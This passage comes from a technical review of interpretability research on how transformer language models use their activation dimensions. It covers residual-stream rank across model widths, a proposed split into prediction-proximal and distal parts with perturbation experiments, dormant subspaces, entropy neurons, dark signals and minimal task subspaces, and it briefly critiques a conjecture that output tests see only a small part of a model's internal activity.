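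The architecture does not force the attention output into fewer dimensions. In a standard transformer, each head contributes a subspace whose dimension is the width divided by the number of heads. Together the heads could fill the whole space, provided that their subspaces did not overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the subspaces do overlap, and they also trace much of the reduction to the matrix W that maps the heads' combined output z into the residual stream. Along any output direction e,

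variance of the attention output = (variance of z along v) × |v|², where v = We

The matrix can therefore suppress a direction in which the heads vary a lot. If v has a length of 0.1, only 1% of the variance remains. The spectrum of the attention output closely follows the variance of z in the high-variance directions, but the matrix causes most of the decline in the tail.

The low rank of attention outputs does not seem to constrain larger models. Attention outputs used 57% of the width in the smaller Pythia model and 65% in the larger one. One layer's attention may write to only part of the residual stream, but other layers can write to other parts, and the feed-forward layers write to nearly all of it.

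### Different texts, different subspaces

Changing the input text can alter the number of dimensions in use as much as a large change in width. In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream had a rank of 2,000 on code and 3,140 on Chinese text. The ranks of the attention and feed-forward outputs at the same layer hardly changed, so the difference must come mostly from what earlier layers wrote to the stream, or from how the contributions combine.

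The two ranks are not enough to determine whether code and Chinese use the same directions. If the ranks were the dimensions of ordinary subspaces, the two subspaces would share at least 2,000 + 3,140 − 4,096 = 1,044 dimensions, and the code subspace could lie entirely inside the Chinese one. A researcher could measure the overlap by comparing the directions or by finding the rank of both texts together. The combined rank would be close to the Chinese rank if the code subspace lay inside the Chinese one, and would equal the full width of 4,096 if the overlap were as small as possible.

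This matters for any comparison of model sizes that uses one kind of text. A larger model might use the same number of dimensions as a smaller one for encyclopedia articles, but use its extra width to keep the representations of articles, code and Chinese text further apart. Mabrok's measurements on Wikipedia passages could not detect such a change. A mixed collection like the one Wang and colleagues used for the Pythia pair is a better test, though it still underrepresents languages other than English.

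### Token identity and context

A larger model could also divide a similar amount of space differently. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, measures how much of the variation among activations reflects the current token and how much reflects the words around it. The method has four steps:

1. Rescale every activation to length 1, which places it on a sphere.
2. Scatter 50 random anchor points over the sphere and divide each activation among them, with the nearest anchors receiving the largest shares.
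3. Add up the shares and compute their entropy, which is high if the activations point in many directions and low if they cluster.
4. Repeat the calculation for one token at a time, then for pairs and triples of adjacent tokens.

Suppose the entropy is 5 bits over all activations and averages 4 bits within a single token. Knowing the token then removes 1 bit of the 5, so token identity accounts for 20% of the total.

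The division changes during training. Conklin followed five training runs of BERT, an early Google language model, and five of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. In BERT, activations of different tokens soon became easy to tell apart. For most of the remaining training, these activations overlapped more, while different pairs and triples of tokens became easier to tell apart. Pythia followed a broadly similar course, and its total entropy also fell late in training. Its activations therefore carried more context while pointing in a narrower range of directions.

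Conklin also compares Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and concludes that size affects how models structure their activations. To make different widths comparable, the method cuts each activation into pieces of 32 numbers and averages the entropy over the pieces. This allows a fair comparison of how evenly models use their space, but removes the effect of having more space. Two models could have equal averages even if one were four times as wide and so had four times as many pieces.

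Larger models may also use added width for redundancy. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, found that they could often reconstruct the inputs of image and language models even after adding noise to the activations. They link this tolerance to redundancy. Simple copying would not increase any dimension count. If a model stored one number in ten coordinates, the activations would lie on a straight line, and every measure would give a dimension of 1.

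### Which results conflict

Most of the findings fit together once the measure and the vector are clear.

| Study | Models | Measure | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and Reagen | 70M, 130M and 250M, eight values of D each | entropy rank inside feed-forward layers | nearly proportional to D |
| Jha and Reagen | the same | participation ratio inside feed-forward layers | slower than D, with poor fits |
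| Mabrok | three pairs, 124M to 1.5B | peak intrinsic dimension (TwoNN), Wikipedia text | up 2–7% while width at least doubled |
| Joshi and colleagues | 28 models, widths 768 to 4,096 | intrinsic dimension at the last token of a prompt | mostly 5–37 at every size |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B | entropy rank of the residual stream, from singular values | roughly proportional to width |

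The clearest conflict is within Wang and colleagues' results. They measured Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-4B, which both have a width of 2,560, using the same text, measure and relative layer depth. The residual stream had a rank of 2,327 in Pythia but 990 in Qwen, so the model with more parameters used fewer than half as many dimensions. Wang and colleagues describe the residual stream as close to 90% full, which is true of GPT-2, Llama and Pythia but not of this Qwen model.

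They note that the residual stream can have a low rank on narrow datasets. That might explain the result for Qwen3-8B, which was measured on code, but Qwen3-4B was measured on a broad mixture of text. A few coordinates with very large values could be responsible, since earlier Qwen models have them. Wang and colleagues excluded activations of extreme length, but that would not remove a coordinate that is large on nearly every token. Until someone tests this, differences between families look at least as important as differences in width, and a trend across models from several developers could easily be due to the researcher's choice of models.

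The evidence on last layers is also mixed. Joshi and colleagues report that larger models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer. Mabrok's estimates show the same pattern for OPT and Pythia but the opposite for GPT-2. The two studies used very different prompts, and Mabrok sampled very few activations, so the disagreement may not be real.

Extending any of these trends to the largest models would be risky. The widest model in these studies, Pythia-12B, has a residual stream with 5,120 coordinates, compared with 16,384 in Llama 3 405B. Adding experts does not widen the residual stream, so if its rank were already near 90% of its width, the rank could grow by only about a tenth. The participation ratio could rise much further. The table includes no trend for the participation ratio of the residual stream, which Guda measured in eighteen models.

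## Do the added dimensions lie away from the next-token output?

Most added dimensions lie nearly at right angles to any one token's readout direction, but so do almost all directions in a large space. Guda makes the stronger claim that the part of the residual stream tied to the current prediction stays about the same size in every model, and added width goes into the rest. The measurements support the constant size, at least on small sets of prompts, but they do not show that models fill the added space. The method also sorts directions mainly by variance, so it is a poor guide to how close they are to the output.

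### Four parts of an activation

Guda recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and split each activation into four perpendicular parts:

1. The prediction direction is the readout vector of the token the model goes on to predict. If a model answers "Yes" to "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?", this part is the activation's component along the readout vector for "Yes".
2. The discriminative part comes from removing that component from every activation and finding the principal directions of what is left. It consists of the leading few, and the participation ratio of the remainder sets their number.
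3. The situational part comes from removing those directions as well and repeating the procedure.
4. The complement is everything that remains.

In Llama 8B, which has a width of 4,096, this typically leaves about 4,081 dimensions for the complement. Guda calls the other three parts collectively the "prediction interface" and describes them as prediction-proximal (near the prediction), while the complement is prediction-distal (far from it).

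The eighteen models come from six families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters and widths from 2,880 to 8,192. Eight are base models, which have learned only to predict text, and ten have had further training to follow instructions. Guda gave them three sets of prompts:

- 224 short-answer prompts, made from 14 questions with 16 versions each. The versions combine four changes of form, such as a paraphrase or a cluttered introduction, and leave the answer the same.
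- 96 story openings in 12 categories, such as "After finding the envelope of cash, I decided to keep it."
- 84 mixed prompts in 21 groups of four, including Japanese narrative, Python code and mathematical proofs.

### How the counts change with width

On the short-answer prompts, the participation ratio averaged 4.0 for the discriminative part and 10.5 for the situational part across the ten instruction-tuned models. It ranged from 33 to 65 for the complement. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same family, with values averaged over five layers.

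| Models | Width | Discriminative | Situational | Complement | Complement, base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B → 27B | 3,584 → 4,608 | 4.7 → 3.8 | 9.0 → 7.6 | 34.0 → 33.0 | 38.3 → 60.2 |
| Llama 8B → 70B | 4,096 → 8,192 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 9.8 → 9.5 | 40.0 → 36.0 | 47.2 → 54.8 |
| Qwen 14B → 72B | 5,120 → 8,192 | 3.7 → 4.3 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 45.7 → 42.5 | 53.8 → 64.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B → 120B | 2,880 → 2,880 | 2.3 → 3.2 | 11.8 → 12.5 | 48.2 → 64.7 | – |

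In the Llama pair, the clearest case, the larger model is twice as wide, but none of its counts is higher after instruction training. Across all ten models, the correlation with width was +0.27 for the discriminative part and −0.28 for the situational part. Neither differs significantly from zero, though ten models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

Story openings gave a higher and more variable count for the discriminative part, averaging 13.6 and ranging from 5.9 to 23.4. This count did not consistently increase with width either. It fell from 9.3 to 5.9 in the Gemma pair and from 14.3 to 12.8 in the Qwen pair, but rose from 9.3 to 10.7 in the Llama pair.

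In all three pairs of base models, the larger model had the higher count for the complement, by 16% in Llama, 19% in Qwen and 57% in Gemma. The Gemma count varied a lot between layers, and three pairs cannot establish a trend. But Guda's statement that the complement's effective dimension does not grow with width relies on the instruction-tuned models, and the base models suggest the opposite.

### In what sense does the complement expand?

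Guda's abstract describes the complement as expanding with model scale. The number of dimensions available to it does grow, because the complement is what remains of the model's width after subtracting the other parts. If those parts take up about 15 dimensions in every model, the complement has about 4,081 dimensions at a width of 4,096 and about 8,177 at a width of 8,192. These counts would be the same even if the activations never varied along the added dimensions.

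In the body of the paper, Guda distinguishes available dimensions from effective ones and concludes that "width buys ambient room, not effective dimensionality, anywhere". This conclusion goes too far in the other direction, because the participation ratio barely increases when activations gain more low-variance dimensions.

Wang and colleagues found that the entropy rank of the residual stream in Pythia models rose roughly in proportion to width, which suggests that the tail of low-variance directions does lengthen in real models. Guda's largest set had 224 prompts, far too few to show this. The two studies are compatible if the number of high-variance directions stays small while the tail grows.

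### Could these prompts have shown growth?

Sample size alone probably did not keep the counts flat. Under the sampling rule that Chun and colleagues derived, a true participation ratio of 4 would be measured as almost exactly 4 with 224 prompts. The bias is larger for the complement, but if its true count had doubled between the Llama base models, the measured count would still have risen from 47 to about 78. Guda measured 55.

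This calculation treats the prompts as independent, but the sixteen versions of each question are not. The 14 questions differ from their average along at most 13 directions, and each of the four two-way changes of form adds at most one more. If the question and each change of form affected a model's activations separately, the activations would therefore vary along at most 13 + 4 = 17 directions, whatever the model's width. Interactions between question and form could add more directions, but there is little reason to expect large interactions from these prompts.

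Guda responds to the related worry that the estimator might have reached its ceiling. The same measure is about 4 on short answers, about 14 on story openings and 65 in the complement, so it had room to rise. This answers the worry well, but it also suggests that the prompts largely determine the count. If 14 easy questions require about the same number of distinctions in any competent model, a larger model does not need more dimensions to answer them.

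A later experiment makes this more likely. In a post about the paper, Guda reports that increasing the number of distinct items while holding the number of prompts fixed widened the spectrum substantially. Adding clutter or changing the format barely affected it. Guda also found that separating the broad groups takes about five or six dimensions for both short answers and story openings. Almost all the difference between the two sets comes from the greater variety within each group of story openings.

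The existing results show that models of different widths use similar numbers of high-variance directions to distinguish the same few prompts. A better test would give small and large models many thousands of varied texts, including some that only the large models can handle well.

### Are the prediction-proximal parts close to the prediction?

In the post, Guda explains that "proximal" means early in the variance ordering. It doesn't mean at a small angle to the prediction direction, because the method removes that direction before finding the others, which puts the discriminative part, the situational part and the complement all at exactly 90° to it. The prediction-proximal region is therefore one readout direction plus about fifteen of the highest-variance directions perpendicular to it.

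Guda argues that this ordering still reveals something about the output, partly because the prediction direction is 84–87° from the main axes of variance when averaged over layers. On this view, the largest variations lie away from the readout so that they don't disturb the choice of token. But the measured angles are no larger than chance would produce, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is about 89° from any given axis and about 87° from a twelve-dimensional subspace. In the last layer, the angle on short-answer prompts fell to about 73°, so the prediction direction there was much closer to the high-variance directions than a random direction would be.

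A comparison with ordinary principal directions provides better support. For each part, Guda divided the average distance from an activation to its eighth-nearest neighbour by the average distance between all activations. A low ratio indicates tight local clusters. The ratio was lowest in the discriminative part and highest in the complement. When Guda split the ordinary principal directions into groups of the same sizes, the difference between the groups was smaller for every model and prompt set. It was 80% as large on short answers, 71% on story openings and 46% on mixed prompts.

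Removing the prediction direction therefore does change the result, but it is unclear whether the predicted token matters or whether removing any direction that varies from prompt to prompt would do the same. Guda notes in the limitations appendix that the analysis still needs to be repeated with another token's readout vector or a random direction as a control. Guda also notes that nobody has tested whether the discriminative and situational parts line up with the runner-up tokens, which would be a more direct sign of closeness to the output.

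Guda also found that, in the complement, prompts from the same group were less alike than prompts from different groups in 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set. This may be a by-product of the method. Guda suggests that the complement may hold the adjustments each prompt needs to reach the right output, but says the experiments do not explain the result.

Simple arithmetic could produce the effect. If the discriminative and situational parts absorb all the differences between group averages, the deviations that remain within a group of m prompts must sum to zero. The deviations of two prompts in the same group then have an average dot product of −1/(m − 1) times their mean squared length, while the average for prompts in different groups is zero. The effect should therefore be strongest in small groups, and for the leading directions of the complement, its average size did fall from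 0.44 with groups of four to 0.25 with groups of eight and 0.15 with groups of sixteen.

### Other ways to define closeness to the output

Researchers can also define closeness to the output by how a direction affects the token scores. *ScopeSAE* (2026) builds a "prediction subspace" from up to four logit gradients, the directions in which a token's score rises fastest. It then takes an imperfect reconstruction of each activation and adds back different parts of the error. With four gradients, restoring the part inside the subspace lowered the prediction loss by 0.128, while restoring only the part outside it raised the loss by 0.351. Directions outside this output-based subspace therefore still had a large effect on next-token prediction.

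Low average influence on the scores doesn't reliably show that a direction is irrelevant to the output either. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) sorted the directions of the final vector by how strongly the readout amplifies them, then replaced the activation's component in the weakest 5% with its average value over other documents. In all ten models (70 million to 8 billion parameters), this moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

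This is because most tokens have almost no chance of being chosen. After "She poured the milk into the", suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 50% each. Raising one score by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the split to 88% and 12%. The same change to two very unlikely words has almost no effect. Xu found that the weakly amplified directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. However, the total change in the prediction exceeded the random one in only 47–68% of documents, depending on the model.

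These directions differ from those in Guda's complement, which depends on variance across prompts. But Xu's result shows that a direction can have little effect on most token scores and still determine which token scores highest, so weak alignment with the readout doesn't establish that a direction lies away from the next-token output.

### Changing the complement

Guda also changed parts of the activation in the ten instruction-tuned models and compared the resulting text with each model's normal output. Two of the experiments altered the complement once, about 12% of the way through the layers, as the model produced its first token. Scrambling shuffled the complement's coordinates and flipped some of their signs at random, which kept its length but destroyed its direction. Halving cut its length in half without changing its direction.

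On the 84 mixed prompts, scrambling left 6.1% of outputs unchanged and halving left 38.8%. When Guda made the same changes about 70% of the way through the layers, the figures were 9.6% and 47.4%. Most of the altered outputs were still coherent. After early scrambling, 74% were minor rewordings and 2.5% were failures such as gibberish or a switch of language. In one case, a Gemma model was given a Chinese story about a foggy city and continued it in English. Later layers could still use attention to read the intact activations at earlier positions, which may be why the model kept to the subject.

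In a third experiment, Guda replaced the complement at every step with its value from one step earlier. In all ten models, every output had diverged from the normal one by the second token, though nine of the models received only 20 prompts. Using values from two, three or five steps earlier had the same effect in the two models Guda tested this way.

These results show that the model depends on the complement, which is expected because the complement has about 99% or more of the dimensions. Replacing it with its value from the previous token gives the later layers most of that token's activation, so they would likely produce the wrong next token. Scrambling any other 99% of the stream would probably be just as damaging.

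The complement has a much smaller effect per dimension than the discriminative part. In a test on short-answer prompts, Guda measured how far changing each part moved the predicted probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Scrambling the complement gave 2.85, and randomly rotating the discriminative part gave 0.052. But Guda acknowledges that the complement's large effect is a total over thousands of directions, and per dimension the discriminative part's effect was about twenty times larger.

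### When the output changes

For smaller groups of directions, Guda had the models continue 80 of the story openings and applied a fixed random rotation at every step, about 70% of the way through the layers. Rotating once was not enough, because in the dense models the discriminative part returned to within 2° of its normal direction by the second-to-last layer.

| Rotated directions | Number of directions | Unchanged tokens before the first difference | Different kind of response | Failure |
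|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative part | 12 | 1.2 | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| Situational part | 16 | 5.6 | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Leading directions of the complement | 33–51 | 6.5 | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Random directions | 12 | 22.9 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Complement directions that change most between tokens | 64 (10 in Mistral 7B) | – | 2.2% | 92.3% |

Guda concludes that the discriminative part controls how a response begins and what kind of response it is, while the situational part affects how the response develops later. For example, rotating the discriminative part made Llama 8B tell the user that the question seemed incomplete instead of continuing a philosophical argument.

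The size of the change could explain the same pattern. A random rotation moves an activation further when the rotated part is longer, and the discriminative part contains the directions with the most variance. A large disturbance can change the first token, while a small one may have no visible effect until the model reaches a near-tie between two tokens. This would also explain why random directions took longest to change the output, and why the leading directions of the complement behaved like the situational part. Each of those leading directions has less variance, but there are two to three times as many of them. Rotating each part so that the activation moves equally far would distinguish the two explanations.

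The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that specific directions in the complement matter. Guda found the directions along which the complement changes most from one token to the next, and rotating them made nearly all the outputs incoherent. Rotating a similar number of the complement's other leading directions caused failure only 9% of the time, so the number of directions rotated is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. The two disturbances may also have differed in size, however.

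### Does scrambling create activations the model never meets?

The complement almost certainly contains most of the average activation, because Guda subtracts the average when looking for principal directions but not when splitting each activation. Scrambling the complement then destroys a component that is nearly the same for every prompt and that later layers have always received. Some of the damage could come from losing this component, and that part would not be evidence about prompt-specific information.

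Halving the complement also puts it far outside its normal range. In the seven models Guda checked, the length of the activation at a given layer typically varied by only 2–4% between prompts. But the next layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, which removes most of this change. If the complement makes up nearly all of the activation, halving it is close to halving the whole vector, and rescaling undoes that.

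This weakens Guda's conclusion that direction matters more than magnitude in the complement. The two changes also differ in size. Halving the complement moves it by half its length, while scrambling it into an unrelated direction moves it by about 1.4 times its length, or 2.8 times as far. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the difference in distance alone would make scrambling about eight times as disruptive. The measured ratio was about 60, so direction may still have an effect. Guda also cites a 2026 experiment by Vardhan and Sai Teja that matched the distances in Pythia models and found more damage from changes of direction.

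Xu's method avoids part of the problem by replacing a component with its average, which removes what is particular to one document but keeps the constant background. The out-of-date complement in Guda's third experiment is also more natural than a scrambled one, since the model produced it one step earlier, but combining it with the current discriminative and situational parts is still artificial. A cleaner experiment would swap the complements of two prompts at the same position, or replace each with an average, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere.

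### What the output can reveal

Guda sees these results as a warning for AI oversight. Benchmarks, preference ratings and other output tests measure a model only through its readout. If the prediction interface stays narrow while the complement grows, such tests would capture a shrinking fraction of the model's internal activity. Guda thinks written reasoning would help only partly, because each of its tokens comes through the same readout.

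The interface's share of all available dimensions falls from 0.36% in Llama 8B to 0.18% in Llama 70B, while its share of effective dimensions goes from about 27% to 29%. Only the first calculation supports the warning that the fraction shrinks, and its denominator includes directions that the model may hardly use.

The readout also preserves more information than the argument suggests. It produces far more scores than the activation has coordinates, so the full list of scores determines the vector that entered the readout unless some directions have exactly no effect. Most of the information is lost when the model selects a single token, so an evaluator with access to all the scores would see much more than the token reveals. Later layers can also move information from the complement of a middle layer into directions that affect the scores.

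In the post, Guda describes the inference from the geometry to what the output can reveal as a conjecture. The experiments measured how much disturbing part of the activation changes the output, but did not test whether an observer could work out what that part contained from the output. Guda also says the claim that most needs challenging is that the interface stays narrow in much larger models, since the widest model in the study had 8,192 activation coordinates.

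## Are low-variance dimensions idle?

Models use many of their low-variance dimensions. Variance is a poor test of whether a model uses a dimension, because some high-variance directions have no effect on the output and some low-variance ones determine it. Models can lose some of their low-variance dimensions with only a modest drop in performance, but larger models clearly tolerate this better in only one of the four model families compared below.

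### Three senses of "unused"

A dimension can be unused because activations never vary along it. It can also be causally disconnected, meaning that activations vary along it without affecting the output. Or it can be dormant, with no effect at its normal values but a substantial effect at unusual ones.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) formally defines disconnected and dormant subspaces. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and M(x; U ← u) its output when a researcher sets the activation's component in a subspace U to the value u. Let u(y) be the normal value of that component on another input y.

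- U is causally disconnected if M(x; U ← u) = M(x) for every value u.
- U is dormant if M(x; U ← u(y)) ≈ M(x) for nearly all pairs of ordinary inputs x and y, but some other value of u changes the output substantially.

Variance is not part of either definition. A direction that never varies is dormant if variation along it would affect later parts of the model, and disconnected if it would not. Dormancy also depends on the inputs, so a direction dormant on encyclopedia articles could be active on code.

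Makelov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and outputs x again.

| Hidden value | On input x | Weight in the output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(1) | x | 0 | disconnected |
| h(2) | 0 | 2 | dormant |
| h(3) | x | 1 | in use |

The variances of h(1) and h(3) are identical, but only h(3) affects the output.

### How patching can mislead

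Researchers often test a direction by activation patching. They run the model on one prompt and replace the activation's component along that direction with its value from another prompt. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the model stores the relevant information in that direction.

The toy network shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its input is 1 and the other input is 5. Patching h(3) correctly changes the output to 5. But patching along the diagonal between h(1) and h(2) changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected value h(1) differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant value h(2), which changes the output.

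Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary". They searched the hidden activations of one feed-forward layer for a direction that would push the model towards "John" when patched from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. The best direction removed 47% of the gap between the two names' scores, but only 14% once they took out its disconnected part. Patching the layer's entire hidden activation widened the gap by 8%, though it should have narrowed the gap if the layer supplied this information. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

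A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the gap by 141%, enough to reverse the model's average preference. The reduction was 128% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore, and 124% when the whole stream was patched.

Another possible description of the misleading patches is that the layer holds two copies of the information, whose effects normally cancel, and the patch changes only one. In the toy network the two descriptions are equivalent, because rotating the coordinates turns one into the other. Makelov and colleagues consider cancelling copies implausible in real models, since almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would need to contain them.

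A change in the output is therefore weak evidence that a model normally uses a direction. Guda's scrambling experiments have the same limitation, because they gave the complement values it would not normally take.

### Disconnected directions inside feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers must contain disconnected directions whenever their hidden width D is larger than the residual stream's width d. The layer's output matrix maps D numbers to d numbers, so at least D − d independent hidden directions have no effect on the layer's output. When D is 4d, that is three quarters of the total. GPT-2 small has at least 2,304 such directions among the 3,072 in each layer, and Llama 3 8B has at least 10,240 among 14,336.

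Widening only the feed-forward layer increases this fraction. In the widest layers that Jha and Reagen trained, where D is eight times d, it is at least seven eighths.

The extra neurons are still useful. Suppose two neurons have the same output weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output, so that combination is a disconnected direction. Changing either neuron alone, however, does affect the output. A wide hidden layer lets the model compute many nonlinear functions of its input before adding the results, and disconnected directions result from that addition.

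### Weakly read directions in the residual stream

The residual stream usually has no direction with exactly zero effect on the readout, because the readout produces far more scores than the stream has coordinates. One exception is a single dimension in models that subtract the average of the coordinates before the readout. Raising every coordinate by the same amount then has no effect, and Xu excludes this direction from the analysis.

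Many components also read from the stream at earlier layers. Makelov and colleagues found that, after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, at least one later component reads each direction in the stream. Even the matrices that determine where later attention heads attend together cover the whole space.

The readout responds very weakly to some directions. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much the scores change per unit of movement along different directions. In GPT-2 small, the effect drops almost to zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions, which they call an effective null space. Surprisingly, training preserves this space, even though the model could have used it to distinguish tokens.

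These directions can still change the prediction through the vector's length. Just before the readout, the model rescales the final vector to a standard size. Suppose the vector is a + b, where a and b are perpendicular and the readout barely responds to b. Ignoring learned constants, the scores are then proportional to

(readout of a) / √(|a|² + |b|²)

If b is as long as a, every score is about 71% of what it would be without b. For two tokens whose scores would differ by 2 without b, adding b changes the probabilities from 88% and 12% to 80% and 20%. The ranking stays the same, but the prediction is less certain.

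Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last feed-forward layer that work this way, called entropy neurons. They fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the effect on the loss, first letting the rescaling change and then holding it constant. For 100 random neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the rescaling held constant. They found such neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

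*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides further evidence from versions of GPT-2 that work without this rescaling. Removing it from GPT-2 Medium disabled the three main entropy neurons, and the modified models were overconfident. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons, so removing the rescaling may not explain the whole change. Entropy neurons also don't explain all differences in confidence. Post-training changes how confident a model is, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after it.

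Entropy neurons may also do more than adjust confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), fixing these neurons at their average values more often changed whether models relied on the prompt or on stored knowledge than fixing random neurons did.

### Dark signals and attention

Weakly read directions can also carry signals between layers. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the 5% of directions that the readout amplifies least in LLaMA-2 models, and called them dark. It found that they mainly support attention sinks, although Cancedda had expected them to hold long-range information that would otherwise disturb the next prediction.

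An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. Each head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend to something. In LLaMA-2 13B, an early feed-forward layer writes a very long vector at the start-of-text marker, almost entirely in dark directions. Later heads can attend to the marker without bringing in much that affects the token scores. The last few layers then erase the vector.

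Removing the dark component at the start marker alone sharply increased the loss, but swapping dark components between texts at all other positions caused no comparable jump. Cancedda also removed another 25% of the directions after layer 12 while keeping the dark ones. This did far less damage, but it still raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74, a 31% increase in perplexity, so those directions were not idle either.

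Later work partly supports Cancedda's original expectation. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, left the start marker unchanged and swapped dark components at later positions. They gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64, a sequence that models can normally continue by copying. In Qwen3-8B, swaps across four consecutive layers reduced copying accuracy almost to zero over a wide range of depths. As a control, they swapped enough moderately amplified directions to do equal damage on ordinary text, and copying stayed largely intact. The effect of swapping dark components was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B.

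They also tested questions paired with a passage that contradicts what the model has learned, and city questions with no passage. The table gives the share of questions for which the model preferred the intended answer. For the first kind, the intended answer is the one in the passage.

| Model and question | Normal | Dark components shuffled | Control components shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, passage | 88% | 22% | 81% |
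| Qwen3-8B, cities | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, passage | 83% | 65% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The dark directions therefore seem to matter more for using the prompt than for recalling facts, at least in these two models. Kuleshova and colleagues found that, at most depths, the same kind of change had little effect on the loss for ordinary text. Cancedda measured only that loss, which may be why the swaps pointed to the start marker.

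The effect of removing a direction can also depend on where a researcher removes it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) used probes to find directions that encode how deeply brackets are nested. Removing these directions from the residual stream had a negligible effect on behaviour, but removing them only from the vectors that determine attention reduced attention to the top of the stack, the most recent bracket still open, by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

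### Variance and function

A feature's share of the variance need not match its role in the computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary digits: an easy one, the value of one digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature had its own output, so the two had equivalent roles once computed.

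*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. The first two principal directions separated the activations by the easy feature and barely reflected the hard one, so a researcher who kept only those directions would miss half of what the network does.

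Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. A network can also represent a hard feature through several intermediate patterns, which spread its variance over more directions. When the researchers counted all these patterns and trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

Features that are rarer in the training data also tend to get less variance. If larger models mostly add features that are rare, difficult or late to develop, the low-variance tail would grow even though the model uses all of it. This is an extrapolation from much smaller networks, and the bias against such features can shrink or reverse with a different combination of architecture, training method and task.

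High variance can be equally misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the first principal direction of the residual stream in eight models. One test replaced the activation's coordinate along that direction with the overall average, and another replaced it with the average for that position in the text. The table shows the prediction loss.

| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for that position | Random direction removed |
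|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 2.969 |

In Llama, the first principal direction is essential, but only for a value that depends on position, which fits with the very large activation at the start marker. Using the direction's average value at each position undoes about two thirds of the damage from removing it in Qwen, and about a quarter in Pythia. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the second principal direction lowered the loss from 2.759 to 2.665.

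Removing one random direction had almost no effect in any of these models, but this is weak evidence of idle dimensions. One direction among thousands normally holds very little of an activation, and removing many together could do much more damage.

### The smallest subspace for one task

A single task may need very few dimensions. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for the smallest subspace that preserves a model's performance on a task when they remove everything else. At a chosen layer, they replace each activation h with

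μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation on neutral text and the columns of U are perpendicular directions that define the subspace. They adjust U until the restricted model's predictions on the task are as close as possible to the original ones, and repeat the search with different numbers of directions.

The task was to judge whether a one-step argument is valid. In one invalid example, the premises are that a desk is pink and that if it is cool, it is pink, and the conclusion is that it is cool. Two of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B were enough for this task, as was one of the 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma 4 12B. With only these dimensions, average accuracy stayed at 96–99% on three test sets. Removing only these dimensions reduced it to about 50%, which is chance, but largely spared factual knowledge, memory and multiplication.

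These few dimensions probably encode the verdict rather than the reasoning that produced it. The verdict is either "valid" or "invalid", which fits in one dimension, and probes could detect it almost perfectly at about the same depth. Earlier layers generally needed more dimensions. In the last layer tested in Qwen, however, the subspace mainly encoded the answer format. Removing it reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test to 0% when the answers were "1" and "2", but had no effect when they were "A" and "B". The format does not explain the result at layer 22, where removing the subspace largely preserved accuracy on other tasks with the same answers.

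The model doesn't need the remaining 4,094 dimensions to judge these arguments at that layer, but it uses them for other tasks. When Kean and Boix-Adsera removed them, the model got worse at general language prediction and failed at most other tasks. Even if every task needed only a few dimensions, a model that performs many tasks could still use its whole width.

### Do larger models tolerate losing more dimensions?

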